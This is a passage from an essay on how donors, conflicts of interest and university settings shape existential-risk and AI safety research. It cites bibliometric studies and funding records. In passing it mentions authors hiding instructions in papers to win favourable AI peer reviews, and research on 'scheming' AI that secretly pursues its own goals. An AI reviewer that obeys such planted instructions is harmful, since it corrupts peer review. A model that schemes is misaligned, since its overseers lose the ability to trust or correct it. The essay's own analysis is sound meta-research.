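Some donors could profit from companies that their grantees study. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Anthropic went public in November 2026, raising $107.3 billion including a private placement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*). The size of Tallinn's current holding does not appear to be public. The Associated Press put the company's value at about $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, so even a 0.1% stake would be worth about $1.75 billion, roughly three times what all the funders in the table gave in 2025.

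The alleged conflict of interest is that the same people may both gain from an AI company's success and fund research on how governments should regulate it. Without asking for favourable findings, they could shape the research by funding work on making AI safer, which helps a company that markets itself on safety, and neglecting work on whether anyone should build AI.

Tallinn has said that he invested in AI companies to have some influence over them and to take the place of investors who cared less about safety. He has also publicly doubted whether Anthropic, or anyone, should be doing this work. His giving partly supports his stated reasons, because speed limits and liability laws would probably lower the value of his shares. It is hard to see how an off-switch or a general slowdown would enrich an investor in one of the leading companies, although strict rules could hurt new companies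 more than established ones.

In October 2026, Coefficient Giving said that when it and Good Ventures invest in AI or biosecurity companies, they will by default keep no stake and give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Manifund reports that Coefficient wants its funding of AI policy to be independent of any financial interest in the companies affected. Giving away the shares removes that interest for the investments covered, though Coefficient could depart from the default.

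Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares to his charity in 2025, so he no longer profits from them personally. If the charity keeps the shares and later spends the proceeds on AI safety, the money available for research could still rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. Researchers who depend on the charity would then have an indirect interest in the company's success.

The OpenAI Foundation has a clearer conflict of interest because it owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund expects it to spend about $250 million on AI safety in 2026, which would make it the second-largest funder in the table. It had not published a list of those grants by 1 November. Other funders avoid this conflict. The Astralis Foundation, for example, expects to raise about $100 million in 2026 and refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees.

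### Donors who choose people they agree with

When critics say that donors narrow the research, funders and their defenders reply that nobody else would have paid for it, that funders choose people who already hold these views and do not change anyone's mind, and that funders have paid for critics too.

The history mostly supports the claim that public funders have neglected this research. CSER applied to two public funders before it received its first large private grant, and both turned it down. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that American government agencies have had little interest in research on AI alignment. That has begun to change. An American government programme now offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on making AI reliable and understandable. The British government runs an alignment fund of over £27 million, to which several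 private donors and AI companies also contribute.

Donors have also funded critics. Open Philanthropy funded the Global Priorities Institute while David Thorstad, who worked there, was arguing that reducing extinction risk is worth far less than longtermists think. Cremer and Kemp were working at centres that relied on these donors. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which published the article describing AI safety as a closed circle of friends, colleagues and grantmakers in which "groupthink may be mistaken for truth".

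Donors can make a field more uniform just by choosing researchers who already share their views. Suppose universities pay for ten researchers on a subject, three of whom hold a certain view. Donors then pay for 40 more, 36 of whom hold it. The view's share rises from 30 to 78 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind or softened a paper. The number of dissenters also rises, from seven to 11. The donors could truthfully say that they had enlarged the field and supported its critics, even though the critics would be right that it had become more uniform.

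There are signs of some narrowing. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that year and finds that 86 per cent of the money went to AI and 7 per cent to biological risks, though the fund's name would allow a much wider mix. The narrowing can also be political. Coefficient says it sometimes finds outstanding projects that Good Ventures decides not to support, and that some conservative groups working on AI policy are a poor fit for Good Ventures. Partly for this reason, it thinks other donors can often achieve two to five times as much per dollar as Good Ventures does with its last dollar.

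Fashions among funders can also influence what university researchers study. Many newcomers to AI safety want to study mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of an AI model do. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. Two academics in a neighbouring field gave a simpler explanation for their colleagues' move into the subject: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." Most of these researchers probably also find the subject interesting, so the funding need not have made any of them dishonest.

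Research on a narrow topic can still reach a range of conclusions, and this field's conclusions have changed. In 2021 Cremer and Kemp complained that its scholars rarely asked how to stop a dangerous technology. Five years later one of its largest donors was paying for efforts to restrict AI. Rapid progress in AI probably did more to cause this change than their paper did, but the change would be hard to explain if donors had simply fixed the field's opinions.

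A single large donor can also be slow to notice a mistake. Coefficient admits that it took too long to see that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and it was still catching up in 2025. It was glad that the much smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had paid for some of that work in the meantime.

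## How the university setting affects what is published

Donors help decide who gets paid to study existential risk, but employers set the rules on hiring, contracts and publication. A university could therefore affect what its researchers write even if no donor interfered. Several teams have counted and categorised the field's papers, which gives reasonable figures on what it publishes and who writes it. It is much harder to tell how much of this is due to universities.

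### How much there is and who writes it

Nick Bostrom once suggested that academics had published less about human extinction than about dung beetles. Cambridge's CSER later set out to find all the research on existential risk with the help of volunteers. Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2020), in *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, searched Scopus, a database mainly of journal articles, for terms such as "human extinction", "global catastrophe" and "doomsday", and found 12,635 publications. Volunteers read titles and abstracts and marked publications as relevant if they were about a risk that could kill at least roughly 10 million people, end civilisation or wipe out humanity. Fifty-one people assessed 10,001 publications, of which 2,313 were marked relevant by at least one person.

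The volunteers often disagreed. Of the 5,961 publications that two or more people assessed, 1,722 seemed relevant to at least one person but only 628 to at least two. Average agreement on the 1,722 was 56 per cent, on a scale where an even split counts as 50. Agreement was highest for biotechnology, at 74 per cent. Estimates of the field's size therefore depend heavily on who assesses the publications. CSER was still updating the bibliography when Shackelford and colleagues (2024) reprinted the paper.

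Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) used a narrower search for the newest review, *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. They searched OpenAlex, an open database, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437. They grouped these by how many references they shared, then dropped groups on unrelated subjects, such as illnesses that threaten a single patient. That left 1,105 documents in ten groups, on subjects including AI, climate change, pandemics, food security and transhumanism.

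Output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. About a quarter of each year's publications focus on AI. Authors in the United States and Britain account for about 60 per cent of the total, and about 75 per cent of authors are men, judging by their first names. The ten most prolific authors are all men, and many of them work or used to work at FHI, CSER, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute or the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED).

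Of the four organisations, only FHI and CSER were university centres. The two most published researchers, Seth Baum and David Denkenberger, are associated with the other two, which are independent non-profits. A researcher evidently does not need a university centre to publish a lot in this field, though Denkenberger has also held university posts. But Bostrom and Toby Ord, both of FHI at Oxford, wrote or edited the works that Jehn and colleagues consider most influential. OpenAlex records an author's university but not the centre, so it cannot show how much FHI or CSER published.

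The search also missed relevant work that uses neither term, including Jehn's own paper on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war. Nuclear war did not form a group of its own, probably because its researchers had their own field decades before anyone spoke of existential risk. Some of the field's apparent gaps therefore exist only because researchers use different terms. Jehn and his co-authors were also studying their own field. He works at ALLFED, three of the co-authors were at CSER, and Open Philanthropy paid for the research.

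### AI safety and AI ethics

The two main literatures on the dangers of AI are AI ethics, which mostly deals with harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, and AI safety, which mostly deals with systems that might escape control or help someone cause a disaster. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. They used software to find common words and topics, and listed 60 ethics risks and 56 safety risks. One of the two researchers then read every title and abstract in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories.

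The ethics papers were most often about discrimination, especially bias in automated decisions, while the safety papers were mostly about badly specified systems and models that nobody can monitor properly. Ethics researchers frequently involved the people affected by a system in its design, which safety researchers almost never did. The two literatures overlapped on seven kinds of risk, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Their language has also become more alike, mainly because safety papers have come to read more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be responsible for some of this.

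The way the papers were collected makes it difficult to separate the effect of subject from that of setting. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two peer-reviewed conferences. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so the safety papers came from an earlier review and from a list of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. The list includes FHI, CSER, the Global Priorities Institute, GovAI and Berkeley's CHAI, but also OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Safety papers may therefore differ from ethics papers because of their subject, or because many of them come from companies. Only one person assigned the categories, so there is no measure of disagreement like the one CSER's volunteers provided.

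Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked instead at who writes with whom. They used keywords to classify 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same category. The fields still overlapped, as 51 per cent of the authors in the network had used keywords from both. A comparison with chance is more informative and shows a real but moderate gap. Chains of up to five collaborations connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent if the labels had been random.

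They also argue that a few people connect safety and ethics research, since the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields. When authors were randomly labelled as safety or ethics, the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of this dependence on a few people would exist in the network even without a divide between the fields.

### Speed and scrutiny

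According to an essay in Transformer, AI safety researchers worked faster but received less scrutiny because they built their own institutions outside academia. Companies offered money and access to the best models, non-profits offered freedom from commercial pressure, and online forums offered quick publication. The researchers were isolated only partly by choice, because most academics thought the subject "very fringe" until fairly recently, according to David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal. A young researcher who wanted to work on it therefore had few departments to go to.

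The argument is strongest on speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the newest models have changed. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend any of it satisfying reviewers.

It is less clear how much scrutiny the field gave up. Peer review in computer science is unpaid and often poor. Some reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. ICML, a major conference, has condemned this and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to win favourable AI reviews. Peer review does not guarantee varied methods either. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten peer-reviewed conferences, and found that 94 per cent of the safety papers relied on automated measurements. Only 11 per cent of the safety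 papers mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers, though this is partly because the study defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups.

As a historical warning, the essay cites researchers who compare recent work on "scheming" AI, meaning AI that secretly pursues its own goals, to the ape-language studies of 50 years ago, in which enthusiastic scientists read too much into what their animals did. Most of those scientists worked at universities, so working in academia did not prevent the mistake, though it may have helped other academics to find it.

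Many safety researchers publish on LessWrong, an online forum, or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. They get detailed comments there within days, but mostly from people who already share their assumptions. Joining the Alignment Forum requires the trust of existing members, and working on the subject professionally is not enough. When Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual conferences, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write conference papers, and were too busy. Some work is duplicated as a result, and academics who study language models complain that newcomers keep rediscovering old methods.

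Preprint servers, where authors post papers before review, are a poor test of the argument because machine learning academics use them just as readily. Forums, however, make the field harder to measure. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed papers, acknowledges that it leaves out preprints and forum posts. Jehn's review also misses forum posts because scholarly databases don't cover them. Bibliometric studies therefore best represent the researchers who publish most like ordinary academics.

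Computing power is a more serious obstacle for universities. By Transformer's estimate, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. By comparison, Open Philanthropy provided only $1.1 million for CHAI's computing cluster. But much of the research in this field does not require training such a model, and a philosopher or a China analyst needs very little computing power. Access also varies within companies, and some employees report having little more computing power than academics do.

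Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared papers from five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025:

| Measure | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 383 | 795 |
| All generative AI papers, adjusted for shared authorship | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Citations of those papers | 119,845 | 78,858 |
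| Citations per paper | 78 | 22 |
| Share of papers on high-stakes uses | 4% | 6% |

The universities published about twice as many safety papers as the companies, so a shortage of computing power had not kept them from doing safety research. The companies' papers got far more attention, perhaps because they were better, because other researchers build on the companies' models, or because a famous company's papers are widely read regardless of quality.

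The last row is the most useful for judging independence. It covers subjects that could embarrass a company or expose it to lawsuits, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial advice, and copyright. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched the company's papers for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. This account is anonymous and concerns only one company, but it gives a plausible reason for the low figure of 4 per cent. University researchers do not face that kind of review, yet their share was only 6 per cent.

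A likely explanation, from Strauss and colleagues, is that only the companies have the records of how people use their products. When companies share data with academics, they often require approval before publication. Independent researchers can therefore lack the data to make findings that they would be free to publish. Universities do have one advantage for research on users, because their ethics boards can approve experiments on people. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that the lack of such boards at companies and non-profits holds this research back, particularly when it is risky.

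### How a setting can change the work

A university can affect its researchers' output through promotion, hiring, contracts and reputation.

Universities promote researchers mostly for articles in good journals, which gives researchers a reason to choose questions that journals will accept. The Global Priorities Institute required its economists to write regularly for top journals. Companies have less reason to care about journal publication. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) suggests that they use preprint servers to spread findings quickly and are less interested in scholarly esteem. The pressure to publish in journals probably improves the arguments in a paper, but it discourages work that journals don't publish, such as software, forecasts or confidential briefings.

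The host department's discipline limits who a group can hire. FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from outside philosophy. It could hire junior researchers in AI and biology, but they had few senior colleagues in their own subjects to supervise them. This shortage of supervisors probably affects the quality of the work more than the choice of topic. A host in the group's own discipline, like CHAI's computer science department, avoids this problem but may keep out people with other training.

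Researchers on short contracts have reason to choose short projects. At CSER, assistant professors on four-year contracts may have to leave before the centre's first doctoral students finish. The effect is stronger for postdoctoral researchers. For example, a researcher on a two-year contract might need an accepted paper by the time they start applying for jobs, six months before the contract ends. If a journal takes nine months to accept the paper, only nine months remain for the research. GovAI also offers two-year contracts, so the problem is not limited to universities.

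A university's name makes people more willing to listen, and CSER's founders openly hoped to put some of Cambridge's reputation behind their subject. Where work is published can also add to its reputation. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that AI companies submit their most important technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that their own websites cannot. A group that relies on a university's name may also avoid subjects that could embarrass the university, although this would be hard to detect from what it publishes.

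### Why cause is hard to show

There are too few groups for a statistical comparison, and they differ in almost every respect. The two most similar are FHI and the Global Priorities Institute, which for several years had the same host faculty and main funder but took opposite approaches to journals. The faculty's rules evidently left directors a lot of room to pursue their own aims, so it would be rash to attribute either group's output to the faculty.

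Donors and universities also choose which groups to support, and researchers choose where to apply, so a university centre can publish more journal articles than a think tank without changing how anyone works. Open Philanthropy supported a centre at Berkeley because Stuart Russell was there and already cared about AI risk. His group would probably have written technical papers at any university with a good computer science department. Researchers who enjoy writing for journals are more likely to apply to places that reward it.

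By Silva and Oduro's figures, safety papers grew from 0.5 per cent of papers at the ten conferences in 2020 (about 35) to 6.4 per cent in 2025 (about 1,290). GovAI left Oxford and FHI shrank and closed during that period, but almost any group would have written more about AI by the end of it, whether or not it stayed in a university.

Funding also shifted. In a comment under a forum summary of his review, *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn apparently called the paper "a bit like a requiem to the field", because so much funding had gone to AI that groups working on other risks were running out of money. ALLFED was having to cut many of its programmes. If papers on food security become rarer, later researchers could easily attribute the decline to a change of institution when the cause was a loss of funding.

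Publications on these risks dipped in 2020, and Covid-19 explains the dip much better than Oxford's freeze on FHI's hiring that year. The freeze came late in the year, and papers on pandemics increased while those on other subjects stagnated or fell.

A more informative study would follow researchers before and after they left a university and compare them with similar researchers who stayed. This would control for fixed differences between researchers, such as a preference for journals, and for trends that affect everyone. Suppose those who left went from publishing 60 per cent of their work in journals to 30 per cent, while those who stayed went from 60 to 45. Leaving would then account for (60 − 30) − (60 − 45) = 15 percentage points, half of the drop among those who left.

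Comparing what researchers published before and after GovAI left the university in 2021 is an obvious way to test the setting's effect, but the comparison is imperfect. Several people kept posts at FHI while working for the new organisation, and those who moved may have done so because they already wanted to do more policy work. FHI's closure would be a better test in one way, since the staff did not choose when to leave. But by then the institute had lost much of its staff, and those who remained still chose where to go next.

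Either study would have to include reports and forum posts as well as journal articles, or a change of outlet would look like a fall in output. It should also leave out the first year or so after a move, when people are still publishing work from their old job. To assess quality, the investigators could ask experts to rate papers without knowing who wrote them or where. They would also need to interview authors about projects they dropped and why, because a list of publications cannot include a paper that an employer discouraged someone from writing.
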